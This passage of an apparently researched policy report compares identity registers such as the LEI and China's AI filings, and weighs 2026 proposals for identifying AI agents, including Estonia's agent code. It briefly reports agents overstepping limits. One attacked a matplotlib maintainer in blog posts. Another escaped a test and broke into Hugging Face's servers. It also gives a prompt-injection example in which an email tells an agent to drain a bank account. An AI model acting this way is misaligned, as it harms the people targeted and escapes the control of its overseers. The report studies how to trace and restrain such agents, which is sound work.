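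Most agents would still be absent from the database. When the Commission prepared the Act, it estimated that 85% of AI systems would face no requirements, according to its general *Frequently Asked Questions*. The agent that attacked matplotlib's maintainer wrote code and blog posts, which are not among the listed uses. An agent that belongs in the database gets one entry for the whole product, however many copies are running. If a registered recruitment agent wrongly rejected an applicant, its entry would identify the company that sold it, but would identify the employer that ran it only if that employer was a public authority.

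## Registers that are used, and what separates them from the rest

Two registers that people do join help test the explanations drawn from the failures. One lists organisations that take part in financial markets, and the other lists AI services offered to the public in China.

### The Legal Entity Identifier

The Legal Entity Identifier (LEI) is a 20-character code for a company, fund or other organisation that carries out financial transactions. Governments introduced it after the 2008 financial crisis, according to Finadium's *FSB publishes peer review of implementation of the Legal Entity Identifier*. During the crisis, banks and regulators struggled to work out which firms were exposed to one another. The G20 group of large economies backed the idea in 2011 and asked the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators, to plan it. G20 leaders endorsed the plan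 in June 2012, according to The OTC Space's *Comments on the FSB’s Recent Report on the Global Legal Entity Identifier*.

An organisation pays one of several competing issuers, such as Bloomberg, for its LEI. The issuer checks the organisation's name, address and legal form against public sources. The organisation and the issuer are then supposed to review the record at least once a year, according to *The LEI in Numbers* (Kech, 2026). Kech runs the Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF), which oversees the issuers.

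The FSB's *Thematic Review on Implementation of the Legal Entity Identifier* (2019) found that adoption went best where regulators made the LEI compulsory across several markets or as part of an international standard. The EU did this with a rule traders called "no LEI, no trade". From 3 January 2018, an investment firm could not carry out a reportable trade for a client eligible for an LEI until the client supplied one.

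The rule made investment firms gatekeepers. Each client had to go through a firm that would notice a missing code, so regulators did not have to find unregistered clients themselves. The law firm Wedlake Bell (2018) expected firms to turn such clients away rather than risk enforcement action over a defective report.

Many clients were still not ready in December 2017. Two weeks before the deadline, ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, announced a six-month grace period. A firm could serve a client without an LEI if the client gave it the documents needed to apply for one on the client's behalf, according to ICMA's *ESMA statement to support the smooth introduction of the LEI requirements* (2017). Compliance specialists complained in *Industry slams ‘unhelpful’ last-minute Mifid LEI relief* that the relief came too late to save them from drawing up "no-trade lists".

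Issuers gave out more than half a million Legal Entity Identifiers (LEIs) in 2017, according to WatersTechnology's *LEI Grace Period Ends July 2*. A-Team Insight put the pace at 10,000 a day when MiFID II took effect and about 600 a day in spring 2019. By then the total was 1.4 million, so more than a third of all LEIs dated from 2017. McDowell reported in *MiFID II LEI grace period to end on 2 July* that ESMA let the grace period end on schedule in July 2018 because coverage had surged. The FAA gave drone pilots a similar extension for Remote ID, but no third party could stop a drone from taking off without it.

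### Why so many LEIs lapse

GLEIF's *Global LEI System Business Report* (2026) counted 3,106,013 active LEIs on 30 June 2026. "Active" excludes codes that issuers have retired because the organisation closed, but includes out-of-date records. Only 62% of these LEIs were in good standing. Holders of the other 38%, nearly 1.2 million codes, had missed their annual renewal.

The share of LEIs that have lapsed has grown. In 2019 it was 26%, or about 368,000, according to A-Team Insight. The number of lapsed LEIs has since roughly tripled, while the total number of LEIs has little more than doubled.

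A lapsed record may still be correct, since many companies keep the same name and address for decades, but the company may also have moved or merged without anyone updating its entry. Issuers had matched every basic detail to public sources for 87.9% of LEIs, though not necessarily in the past year. GLEIF's *Global LEI Data Quality Report* (2026) gives an average quality score of 99.99 for August 2026, so the score evidently depends little on whether holders renew.

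LEI lapse rates differ widely between countries. LEI Worldwide, a vendor, calculated from GLEIF's statistics for April 2026 that 60% of American LEIs and 55% of British ones had lapsed, against 15% in India. It attributes India's lower rate to the country's central bank, which ties the LEI to continuing obligations. For example, since the end of April 2024 a borrower with total exposure of 100 million rupees or more has needed an LEI before a bank can renew or enlarge its credit, according to GLEIF (2024). Borrowers have to return to their banks regularly, which gives the banks repeated chances to check their LEIs.

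In Europe, an investment firm's client must have an LEI before it trades, but it still has one if it stops renewing it. Draft EU rules on derivatives went further by requiring only the side that reports the trade to keep its own LEI renewed (Better Regulation, *Identification of counterparties*, 2021).

LEI Worldwide also suggests that vendors in the US and Britain compete to issue codes and neglect renewals. This is less convincing, because GLEIF ranks the US as its second least competitive large market. China is the least competitive, and 97.8% of its LEIs had lapsed in June 2026. A simpler explanation is that the organisation holding an LEI pays to renew it, while regulators and other firms get much of the benefit. The FSB identified this mismatch as an obstacle in 2019. A company that needed an LEI for one trade has little reason to pay again.

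Anyone who uses LEI data can challenge a record, so users can get some errors corrected. In August 2026 about 80% of challenges led to an update, and issuers took five days on average to close one. The 80% figure doesn't measure the share of all records that are wrong, since people presumably challenge the entries that look wrong to them.

The records also contain little about ownership. Nearly all holders answer the question about parent companies, but 89% report no direct parent, and only 4% name one that has an LEI. GLEIF defines a parent as a company whose accounts include the subsidiary's, so the answers would not normally show that one person owns two small companies. Phone companies removed from a registry can exploit the same gap to return under new names.

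### China's filing system

China requires companies to file certain algorithms and AI services with the government. Rules in force since March 2022 cover algorithms that recommend, rank or filter online content, and rules from January 2023 cover "deep synthesis", such as generated voices and virtual people. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, by the lawyers 解, 任 and 周 (2026), explains that the duty applies to services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people. Under the 2023 rules it also applies to the companies that supply the technology.

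A separate set of measures applies the same test to generative AI. Providers file through their local cyberspace authority, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026). A service normally needs a national filing, but an app that directly calls a model somebody else has filed needs only a local registration. App developers can therefore avoid the national filing by building on a filed model, which gives the company behind that model something to sell them.

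By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed the national filing and 955 apps or functions had registered locally, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The totals at the end of 2025 were 748 and 435, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). National filings thus rose by two thirds in ten months, and local registrations more than doubled. Foreign companies also file. Apple completed a filing to extend its Apple Intelligence service to tablets and laptops, according to a headline carried by Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026).

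An app that is already running must display the name of the model it uses and the filing or registration number, either prominently or on its product page. An app store could easily ask for this number before listing the app, and a customer could look it up. A dishonest developer could copy a number from another product, so anyone checking it would have to compare it with the official list.

Officials also pursue products after launch. In the first stage of a 2026 campaign against AI abuses, they dealt with more than 14,000 offending products, according to Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026). There were 2,200 generative AI filings and registrations in October, so even if every listed service had been among the offenders, more than 11,000 of the products would have had no entry of their own. Some may not have needed one, and one entry may cover several products, but the comparison still suggests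 that many AI products in China operate outside the register, legally or not.

The entries may also be out of date. About 1,100 services were already on file, but only one service's filing information changed in September and October 2026. AI companies update their products much more often. The filings may be too general for most updates to require a change, or companies may not be reporting the updates.

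The system discourages some speech. Filing requirements depend on influence on the public, so a company would have to file a weak chatbot with a mass audience but might not have to file a powerful coding agent sold to a few businesses. The authorities that handle the filings also police content, and the same campaign removed more than six million items of illegal information. A company that needs their permission to launch has a strong reason to make its model avoid subjects they dislike.

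Filing also delays market entry. According to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026), companies in Beijing had filed 216 large models by February 2026, and officials had cut the average filing time to two months by offering companies individual guidance. A two-month wait makes filing look more like applying for approval than giving notice. A large company can absorb the delay more easily than a start-up.

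### The cases compared

The table compares these two registers with the earlier ones. "Checker" means whoever looks for an entry at the moment of use, such as when a call arrives or a drone takes off.

| Register | Legal authority | Unit | Checker | Registrant's gain | Correction | Who consults it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CB radio licences | US federal rules | Operator's station | Nobody | Legal use, but nothing practical | Renewal every five years | FCC, occasionally | FCC ended them in 1983 |
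| UDDI | None | Web service | Nobody | Customers, in theory | Left to registrants | Probably few customers | Closed in 2006 |
| MCP registry | None | Server | Nobody | Being found | Publishers, with some removals | Other directories | About half of a sample worked |
| US drones | Lost for hobbyists, then restored in 2017 | Owner or aircraft | Nobody | Legal flight | Owners update and renew | FAA, some police | Many entries, few traces |
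| EU robots | Parliament's request only | Robot | Not specified | Perhaps limited liability | Not specified | Accident victims, if built | Never built |
| SBOMs | US contracts; EU law from 2027 | Software release | Nobody | A sale, if the buyer asks | New file for each release | Some buyers | Often incomplete |
| US phone companies | FCC rules | Company | Receiving networks | Can hand over calls | Annual confirmation, FCC removals | Networks, FCC | Well filled, with many bad filings |
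| UK and Dutch algorithms | UK policy; voluntary in the Netherlands | Tool or system | Nobody | Little | Mostly left to public bodies | Unclear | 136 UK records; 5% of known Dutch systems |
| New York hiring audits | City law | Employer's tool | Nobody | Legal use, with some legal risk | Annual audit | Unclear | 18 of 391 employers posted one |
| EU high-risk AI | AI Act | Provider and system | Nobody | Legal sale | Provider, with official oversight | Public and inspectors, once open | Full database due in 2027 |
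| LEI | Financial rules in many countries | Organisation | Investment firms, banks | Can trade or borrow | Annual renewal, user challenges | Regulators, financial firms | 3.1 million active, 38% lapsed |
| Chinese generative AI | National measures | Service or app | Officials; possibly app stores | Legal launch | Companies report changes | Officials; otherwise unclear | 2,200 entries, accuracy unknown |

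To trace a harmful event, an investigator needs a register entry, an identifier that someone could read at the time, a correct record and access to that record. The robot register never had any entries. The Dutch algorithm register and New York's audits also failed for lack of entries, because public bodies and employers left so much out. CB licensing failed mainly because operators seldom gave the call signs that identified them. Drone registration also began without an identifier that people could read at the time. Remote ID has partly fixed this, but some records lack the serial number that the drone broadcasts, and most local police can't look records up quickly.

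People could read the entries in UDDI, the MCP registry and SBOMs, but the entries were often wrong or incomplete. The phone register has the same weakness, made worse by companies that lie. LEI records are public, and the code appears in the transaction reports that need it, so the LEI's weakness is also the accuracy of its records. The weakness of China's register is probably missing entries, judging by the 14,000 products, though the state of its records is unclear.

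Tracing is an unfair test for some of these registers, since UDDI's sponsors wanted to help customers find services and the UK wants public scrutiny of its departments. The comparison also covers only twelve hand-picked cases, two of them chosen because they had filled up. A search for failed registers with strong gatekeepers might find several. The differences between countries within the LEI system are therefore especially useful, because the code and the annual renewal are the same everywhere.

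### Penalties, cost and privacy

How easily someone can detect a missing entry seems to matter more than how severe the penalty is. An investment firm sees that a client has no LEI before it trades, whereas the FCC struggled to find CB operators at all. The LEI spread because firms refused to trade with clients that lacked one, so regulators did not have to catch and fine each client. Weak penalties also seem to explain several failures. Unlicensed CB operators usually got a letter, and New York's fines start at $500. But the phone register still attracted sham filings even though its penalty, removal, is severe.

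Fees and delays don't explain well who joins a registry. UDDI was free and drone registration cost $5, while LEI holders are supposed to pay every year and Chinese companies wait months. A low fee can even do harm, because it lets a banned phone company return under another name at little expense. Fees do help explain why registrants leave, since an LEI holder that has finished trading saves money by letting its code lapse.

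The effect of privacy is harder to assess, because the LEI and the Chinese filings mainly cover organisations, which have less to fear from a public record than hobbyists do. Still, many CB operators and drone owners gave the US government their names and addresses. Privacy concerns had more effect on what happened to the data afterwards, such as who could search the drone register, than on whether people registered. None of the twelve cases shows whether private individuals would keep their entries accurate if a gatekeeper demanded it.

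### Gatekeepers and users

The lack of checks at the moment of use is the best single explanation of why people stay out of most registries in the table. The timing of LEI growth is strong evidence for this, since applications surged just as European firms had to start refusing trades without an LEI, then fell back. Growth still follows such rules. India had the fastest growth of any large LEI market in the second quarter of 2026, at 7.1%, after its central bank made the code compulsory for everyone in the financial markets it regulates.

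A register can collect many entries without gatekeepers, as happened with the five million CB licences and more than a million drone registrations. A gatekeeper can bring in people who would otherwise ignore the rule, but only where they need its service. This is why LEI coverage is high in securities and derivatives markets but patchy elsewhere.

The phone register is the clearest evidence that gatekeepers alone are not enough. Networks can check that a company has an entry but not whether the entry is true, so bad filings accumulated. LEI issuers compare an applicant's details with public sources before they issue a code, which may be why the LEI has had less trouble with false entries. But illegal robocallers profit from giving a false name, and few LEI holders do. Because the two registers differ in both their checks and their registrants' incentives, comparing them doesn't show how well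 the LEI's checks would work against determined liars. Operators of AI agents will include both people who profit from false entries and people who don't.

A registry's lack of users explains its bad records better than its missing ones. Nobody had to rely on most UDDI entries, so nobody noticed when they stopped working. By contrast, the FAA emails drone owners and can reach most of them, and LEI users report errors, most of which issuers fix.

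Regulators and banks around the world use LEIs, yet 38% of them have lapsed. This is probably because users mostly need the code itself to match transactions, and an old address doesn't interfere with that. The empty supplier fields in SBOMs fit the same pattern, since buyers can often do without them. Users therefore tend to keep accurate only the parts of a record that they need in their own work.

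A gatekeeper that checks a record repeatedly can keep the rest of it current, as Indian banks seem to do when borrowers return for credit. But Japan had a higher renewal rate than India in the second quarter of 2026 (89.8% compared with 78.5%, according to GLEIF), even though the credit rule that may explain India's rate does not apply to Japanese companies.

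## Proposals to identify AI agents

Several proposals from 2026 would let tax offices, banks and websites check AI agents, much as Indian banks can check a company's Legal Entity Identifier (LEI) each time it returns for credit. One of the proposals, Estonia's, has become a government bill.

### Estonia's agent code

On 17 June 2026 Estonia's prime minister, Kristen Michal, backed a plan to create "AI ID codes", according to the government's *Prime Minister Michal* (2026). An agent with a code could act for a person, company or organisation within set limits. Its owner might let it view data but not change it, or prepare payments only below a certain sum. The government wanted people to be able to use an AI assistant without giving it access to all their rights, services and data.

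Ilves (2026) explains in *Built for Delegation* that Estonia's plan for AI agents extends a system of delegation that Estonians already use, and that agents would get no new rights or legal personhood. Bloomberg's headline had announced that Estonia would grant AI bots legal rights, and Ilves replies that nearly all the coverage missed the point. He is a former chief information officer of the Estonian government and was writing in a personal capacity.

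Every Estonian resident has an eleven-digit personal code. Government registers, banks, pharmacies and schools file each resident's records under it. The code is not secret and appears on invoices and class lists. To log in or sign as someone else, an impostor would also need that person's ID card or phone credentials and the matching PINs.

Delegation links two codes. When a company lets an accountant file its taxes, she logs in as herself. The tax portal holds a mandate, which records who gave her authority, what she may do and when her authority ends. Ilves counts more than 191 separate permissions he can give for tax and customs reporting alone.

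A bookkeeping agent can prepare the same tax return, but this system doesn't provide for it. Its owner has to let it use her own login, so the tax office can't tell that the agent, not the owner, filed the return. The tax office also has no mandate that would limit the agent to that one task.

Under the design Ilves describes, the owner would request a second code for her machines. It would have the same format as a personal code but probably begin with 9, and the state would keep it in a separate register. She would attach mandates to the second code, and her agents would log in with it.

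### Many agents behind one code

The second code identifies the owner when she acts through machines, not any particular agent. Ilves credits the reasoning to Taavi Kotka, another former chief information officer, who pointed out that a person might run dozens of agents in dozens of versions in a day. Chan and colleagues would instead give every instance an identifier.

Estonia's approach avoids the counting problem that Arbel and colleagues illustrated with the example of a home assistant and its seventeen copies. If all seventeen log in with the owner's agent code, the register needs only one entry, which stays correct after the copies are gone. The owner can also switch AI companies without updating the entry. UDDI and the MCP registry filled up with dead entries partly because they listed software, which changes far more often than its owner does.

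The drawback is that the code can't distinguish between agents. Suppose a shopkeeper runs a bookkeeping agent and a purchasing agent under the same code, and one of them orders 500 printers. The register identifies the shopkeeper, but not which agent placed the order or whether the cause was her own instruction, a faulty software update or a malicious web page. To find out, she would need a separate key or mandate for each agent, and good logs. In Arbel and colleagues' terms, the code provides thin identification, which is enough for a supplier who wants to be paid but not for an engineer who wants to prevent a repeat.

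### The minister's case

The fullest argument for the code is *Before we power businesses with AI agents* (Vahtras, 2026). Liina Vahtras, now Estonia's economy and industry minister, published it shortly before taking office, when she ran e-Residency, which gives foreigners an Estonian digital identity. She worries more about ordinary mistakes on a huge scale than about machines that escape human control. A clerk might send an invoice to the wrong customer, but an agent with access to the whole customer database could send it to thousands.

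One proposal would give agents narrow permissions that expire automatically. An agent might be allowed to order only from named suppliers, up to a fixed amount, for one working day. If something went wrong, the owner could withdraw the agent's access and keep their own login. The owner would be liable for whatever the agent did. Banks and other private services would also learn whether a person or a machine was acting, and could adjust their checks to suit.

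Owners of AI agents have a better reason to register than CB operators had. An owner who shares her login with an agent risks everything the login gives access to, and an agent code with a limited mandate would reduce that risk. Registering probably wouldn't increase her liability either, because an agent that uses her login already appears to be her.

For the same reason, the code would help less with tracing agents to their owners than one might expect. When an agent files a tax return with its owner's login, the tax office already has the owner's personal code. The new code would mainly show that a machine filed the return and limit what else the machine could do. It would not help with an agent like the one that attacked matplotlib's maintainer, because GitHub does not ask its users for an Estonian code.

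Vahtras's defence of the bill is consistent with this modest reading. She said the codes would help people distinguish themselves from machines acting in their name, but would not give agents identities of their own, according to Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia’s AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026).

### A short consultation and a long reply

The government allowed 12 days for comments on the draft law. In *Министр экономики хочет ускорить принятие закона об ИИ-агентах*, a report for the Estonian business newspaper Delovye Vedomosti, Pruul (2026) describes criticism from practitioners, state bodies and lawyers. The other ministries at first said nothing.

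Cybernetica, an IT company that helped design Estonia's digital government, sent an 11-page response calling the draft incomplete, contradictory and inadequately prepared. It said adopting the draft as written could be dangerous and advised ministries not to approve it. Daily Baltic reports that no ministry had approved the draft by the deadline, and that the State Chancellery was the only government body that had.

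Arne Ansper, Cybernetica's development manager, made the main security objection, which is that registering an agent does not make it secure. The agent also needs a way to log in and sign that is about as strong as an Estonian ID card. If its credentials are weaker and its owner gives it broad authority, a thief will target the agent instead of the card. An owner who had never shared her login would then be less safe with an agent code than without one. The objection is weaker for narrow mandates, since a thief who steals the right to view one tax form gains little. But the law would have to make mandates narrow by default, because many owners will approve whatever an agent asks for.

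Estonia's data protection regulator also questioned what an entry in the register could prove, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Kratt Nation paper puts the AI agent’s leash in the receiving system*. An entry can show that a person registered a code, but not that her agent, rather than someone who had stolen the agent's key, took a particular action. To establish that, a court would also need secure credentials and reliable logs. This matters a great deal if the person who registered the code is liable for everything done with it.

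By late October the government had also narrowed its original plan, which would have let both people and companies register, with several agents each. At first, only individuals will be able to register, with one agent each, and the government will see how this works before going further.

One agent per person could mean one code, with any number of programs behind it, or one piece of software. The first reading restricts owners little and fits the design that Ilves describes. Under the second, the owner Kotka describes, who has dozens of agents, would have to leave most of them unregistered or pass them all off as one. Leaving out companies is a larger loss, since the June announcement and Vahtras's essay both emphasised agents that work for businesses.

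The cabinet approved the bill on 12 November 2026, just under five months after Michal's announcement. According to *Estonia’s Code for AI* (Teige, 2026), the bill amends the Public Information Act. It can therefore take effect only after a vote in the Riigikogu, Estonia's parliament. That is slower than a ministerial order, but it avoids the FAA's mistake with its first drone rule, which a court threw out because Congress had not authorised it. Pruul later reported that supporters called the plan a bold step and critics called it a PR trick.

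The critics are right that the proposals are rushed, though they may be too harsh, because shared logins are a real problem. The FAA also rushed its drone rule, and later had to ask hobbyists for the serial numbers it had left out. Weak credentials would be at least as hard to replace once people had given their agents access to bank accounts.

### Who would enforce a mandate

The working-group paper that ComplexDiscovery describes argues that the systems that receive an agent's actions should enforce the limits on its powers. For example, an agent instructed to spend no more than €500 may ignore that instruction if a malicious email tells it to empty its owner's bank account, but if the bank enforces the limit, the attacker gets at most €500.

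The Estonian Information System Authority's *Reason Reserve / Aruait* describes a separate €1 million project, running from May 2026 to April 2028, to work out how public services should check an agent's authority. The project separates permission to read information from permission to act, and both from the approval or signature that only a person may be able to give. For example, an agent that is allowed to retrieve a building record should not automatically be able to apply for a permit. The project will test these checks in one selected service.

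The register could therefore open well before most services can use an agent code. Drone registration began similarly, with numbers that nobody on the ground could read. Estonia is better placed because its public services already look up mandates for accountants and parents. Private services are less certain to take part. The bill would let people register a code, but an owner whose bank ignores agent codes will presumably keep sharing her login with her agent.

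The code would also be of limited use abroad. CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, argues that European digital identity rules are still written as if only people and organisations take part, and that the EU should begin building an identity system for agents. Without one, a Spanish tax office would have no particular reason to recognise an Estonian agent code or the mandates attached to it.

### Senator Warner's draft: access in exchange for vetting

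Under US Senator Mark Warner's draft AI AGENT Act of June 2026, companies that provide agents would go through vetting, and each agent would be linked to a human operator, in return for access to large online platforms.

That right of access would give providers less reason to disguise their agents. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025, alleging that Perplexity's shopping agent entered customers' Amazon accounts while posing as an ordinary web browser. Platforms could also turn away agents from unvetted providers, much as investment firms turned away clients without an LEI.

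A bank gains nothing by refusing a client who has a legal entity identifier (LEI), but a platform such as an online shop may prefer that customers see its own adverts and use its own assistant. It would then have a motive to find fault with a rival agent's credentials. A workable law would therefore need someone other than the platforms to vet agents, and a quick way to appeal against a refusal.

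Like the US register of phone companies, the draft would register providers. There are far fewer providers than agents, so officials could examine each provider. But phone companies on the US register vouched for callers they had not checked, and some banned operators may have come back under new names. To prevent the same problems with agents, vetting would have to cover who controls a provider as well as its name, and providers would have to lose access if they vouched falsely for their operators.

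The act is a draft and has no legal force. Warner's similar ACCESS Act, first introduced in 2019, would have let people authorise registered third parties to manage their accounts on large platforms, but Congress did not pass it. The European robot register was also never created, although a legislature had asked for it, and there too the companies that would have borne the cost objected.

### Registration in tiers

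Kevin Werbach of the Wharton School proposes tiered registration, with more requirements for some agents than for others. The FCC eventually did much the same with radios, letting walkie-talkies operate under general rules while still requiring individual licences for more powerful stations.

A bank can see that an agent wants to transfer €50,000, so it can check whether an ID rule applies if the rule covers agents based on what they do. It cannot see how autonomous an agent is, so a rule based on autonomy would leave each owner to classify her own agent. That could repeat the problems New York had when employers decided for themselves whether the hiring law covered their software.

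An agent can also move between tiers within minutes. A research assistant that only reads websites needs little oversight until its owner asks it to buy something. If the higher tier applied to the purchase rather than the agent, the shop could ask for stronger identification at checkout, and the owner would not have to predict everything the agent might do.

A compulsory tier would need a statute, as drone registration did. A voluntary tier would have to offer a benefit for registering, such as higher spending limits.

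### Signed web requests

Websites already have a reason to identify agents, because automated visitors can overload them or copy their contents. Web Bot Auth, a standard under development at the IETF, lets an operator sign its agents' requests using an existing method for signing web messages.

Suppose a travel firm's agent checks the price of a room on a hotel's website. The firm has created a pair of cryptographic keys and published the public one at a fixed location on its domain. The agent signs its request with the private key and includes a pointer to that domain. The hotel's site fetches the public key and uses it to check the signature. The signature expires after a short time. It also covers the address of the hotel's site, so the hotel can't reuse it to impersonate the travel firm elsewhere.

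OpenAI began signing requests from its ChatGPT agent in 2025, and Cloudflare, which filters traffic for a large share of the world's websites, checks such signatures. Signing helps the operator because sites are less likely to block its agent by mistake. Web Bot Auth is in a much better position than UDDI was, because nobody had to consult UDDI before using a service. A site that uses Web Bot Auth can check the key on every visit, so an operator that publishes the wrong key will soon notice that its agents are having trouble.

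No law requires anyone to sign requests, and a signature proves only that the request came from whoever controls the domain. Someone has to decide which domains deserve trust. Cloudflare has proposed a simple format that anyone could use to publish a list of operators. Visa's scheme for shopping agents uses the same kind of signature to let a shop check whether Visa has approved an agent's operator. Unlike the sponsors of UDDI, Visa has a commercial interest in keeping fraudulent operators off its list.

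A missing signature is harder to interpret than a missing LEI, because people's browsers don't sign their requests and an unsigned visitor could be an agent or a person. A site that refused every unsigned visitor would lose most of its customers. An agent that imitates a person's browser can therefore get into many sites without a signature, and sites have to look for suspicious behaviour to find it.

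### A draft registry and US standards

A more ambitious idea at the IETF, a registry of agent identities, exists as an individual draft. Anyone may submit such a draft, which carries no IETF endorsement and expires after about six months unless its author renews it. The registry could give agents lasting identifiers that don't depend on one company's domain, but no gatekeeper currently asks for them and registrants would gain little. The ERC-8004 identities on Ethereum began with the same disadvantages, and few of them lead to a usable agent.

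In February 2026 the cybersecurity centre of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) proposed a project to show how an organisation could use existing standards to identify the agents it uses, limit their access and record their actions. The typical case is a company whose agents read its files and update its databases. ComplexDiscovery's *Estonia aims to be first to give AI agents official digital IDs* describes the underlying problem as a growing number of automated accounts that hold credentials but have no clear owner.

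Companies can act on NIST's guidance without a law because they control both their agents and the systems those agents use. That kind of control probably helped UDDI survive inside companies. It helps outsiders less, since a customer harmed by a company's agent would have to ask the company for its records. The guidance is also voluntary unless a regulator or a large buyer insists on it. Software bills of materials likewise depended on buyers asking for them, and federal agencies were seldom required to ask.

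The proposals compare as follows. Tiers are missing from the table because a government could add them to almost any of these schemes.

| Proposal | Unit | Gatekeeper | Registrant's gain | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia's agent code | Person, through a second code | Public services; banks if they choose | Can delegate without sharing a login | Bill to amend the Public Information Act |
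| Warner's draft act | Agent provider, with links to operators | Large platforms | Access to those platforms | None unless Congress passes it |
| Web Bot Auth | Operator's domain and key | Websites and the firms that filter their traffic | Fewer mistaken blocks | None; voluntary standard |
| IETF individual draft | Agent identity | Nobody yet | Little so far | None |
| NIST's work | Agent inside an organisation | The organisation's own systems | Better internal control | Voluntary guidance |

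### Agents on private hardware

Anyone with a suitable computer can download a model and run an agent at home. No provider has to approve the agent, keep its logs or give it an ID. Warner's draft would be hardest to apply to such an agent, because there may be no provider to vet. If the law treated the owner as the provider, hobbyists would face checks meant for companies. If it exempted private agents and still gave them access, dishonest operators would claim the exemption.

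Estonia's design copes better with agents on private hardware because the code belongs to the owner, whether her agent runs on a laptop or in a data centre. An owner with a web domain can also sign requests from home. Neither scheme would identify someone who wanted to stay anonymous, but a gatekeeper could still block that person's agent from certain services. An agent on private hardware needs a bank to move money and a laboratory to synthesise biological materials, but it can write an insulting blog post without anyone's permission.

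This suggests judging agent IDs service by service. They can work well where an agent needs something that an honest institution controls. On the open web, where anyone can read and post with little or no identification, they will mostly identify agents whose operators don't mind being identified.

### Copies and sub-agents

A single code shared by an agent and its copies makes the copies easy to trace but complicates limits on what they do. Suppose an owner gives her agent a spending limit of €500, and the agent creates 16 copies of itself. If each of the 17 agents has its own limit, they can spend €8,500 in total. If her bank applies the limit to the code and keeps a running total, they can spend €500 between them. But if she has accounts at two banks, and each keeps its own total, they can spend €1,000. A limit across all services would need a central record of spending, which would be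 slower and would collect much private information.

Sub-agents from other companies are harder to identify. If the shopkeeper's purchasing agent hires a supplier's agent to compare prices, the second agent should not act under her code, since she neither chose it nor controls it. It needs its own credentials and a record of the task it received. Estonia's mandates could in principle record each delegation and whether the recipient may delegate further, as they do for people. However, someone could break the chain at any step, as Chan and colleagues conceded about their links between parent and child instances.

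A cautious rule would let an agent pass on only the powers it has, and for no longer than it has them. An agent allowed to view a tax record until Friday could let a sub-agent view the record until then, but could not let the sub-agent file a return. This would limit any damage to what the owner's original mandate allowed, even if investigators later lost track of who did what.

### Stolen and lent codes

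If someone steals an agent's key, the thief's actions will carry the owner's code. Investigators will quickly find the owner, who may have trouble proving that she was not responsible. Strong credentials and short-lived mandates make this less likely. An owner who notices strange activity can cancel the agent's access, but the agent may have done a lot by then.

Owners can also lend their codes deliberately. Criminals already pay people for the use of their bank accounts, and they could pay for agent codes too. Estonia's limit of one code per person would help, because a criminal who wanted a hundred codes would have to recruit a hundred people. Each would be liable and could lead the police to the recruiter.

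A ban would also be harder to evade than in the phone register, where owners can replace a banned company with a new one. If Estonia barred someone from having an agent code, it could use their personal code to detect any attempt to register again. This is the best argument for tying agents to people instead of companies. Estonia would lose some of this advantage when it admitted companies, unless it also recorded who controlled them.

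### Agents that nobody meant to release

All of these schemes assume that someone has deployed an agent and wants services to accept it. That was not true of the agent system that broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026. Nobody applies for a code for an agent that is supposed to stay inside a test. If it gets out, it may show no ID or use someone else's credentials.

Developers could reduce the problem by giving every agent, including those in tests, an identifier when it starts, and by configuring their networks to drop traffic without one. Running an agent would then identify it automatically, as flying a drone with built-in Remote ID does. This might help a developer notice that one of its own agents had reached the outside world. The network, rather than the agent, would have to attach the identifier, because an agent capable of breaking into another company's servers might also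 be able to remove it.

Ordinary owners can release agents by accident too, for example by forgetting to switch one off. Vahtras's expiring mandates suit this case well, because a forgotten agent would automatically lose its access at the end of the working day or the contract.

### Surveillance and pseudonyms

If agents run more of people's errands, a record of what someone's agents do will become a detailed record of that person's life. A single code makes such records easy to combine. A pharmacy, an airline and a bank that saw the same code could together work out that its owner had bought a certain medicine before flying to a certain clinic.

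Estonians already have a shared number, and Ilves argues that it causes no meaningful identity theft because knowing someone's code is not enough to impersonate them. His argument does not address profiling, for which a number that everyone uses is ideal. He also acknowledges that digital identity abroad usually means a credential that proves one fact and ideally reveals nothing more. A country whose citizens are not used to a shared number, or trust their government less than Estonians do, would have good reason to reject a universal agent number.

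Pseudonyms are a partial solution. The register could give an agent a different identifier for each service and keep the link to its owner secret. The pharmacy and the airline would then hold identifiers that don't match, but a court could order the register's operator to name the owner. This resembles the licence plate that Hadfield and colleagues favour, except that an agent would have a different plate for each service. The register would still hold all the links, so a hostile government or a hacker could expose every owner at once.

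Engineers at Cloudflare have proposed anonymous tokens for agents. An issuer checks that someone is a real customer, then signs a token without seeing its final form. The customer's agent later redeems the token at a website, which can verify the issuer's signature but can't find out whose token it was, even with the issuer's help. If each customer gets 100 tokens a day, the site can limit visits without identifying anyone.

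Anonymous tokens are useless for tracing because nobody has a record linking a token to its operator that a court could order them to reveal. They would suit a news site that only wants to prevent overload, but a bank transfer calls for a pseudonym that a court can trace. A government that required traceable IDs everywhere would collect a vast amount of information about harmless tasks, while the operators it most wanted to find could still disguise their agents as people on the open web.

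## Proposals to register AI models

An AI agent can run on a home computer, but training a leading model takes a large data centre. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, does roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second in training, so a developer would need about 32,000 of them to carry out 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. Few companies can afford that, so a government that wants to register models can start with a short list of firms it already knows.

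### The 2023 proposal

Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly (2023) proposed a national registry in *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*, published four months after OpenAI released GPT-4. They argued that governments could not judge the risks of such models because only the developers knew what they were building and testing, and even they could only guess what their rivals had. They wanted registration to come first and said any further rules could wait until officials understood what they were regulating.

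Under the proposal, a developer would have to describe each large model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities to a secure government office. The developer would keep the model and the data files. The threshold for registration would be near or slightly above GPT-4's size and capabilities. GPT-4's training took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, according to outside estimates. The entries would be confidential, unlike those in the public database that the EU was then planning.

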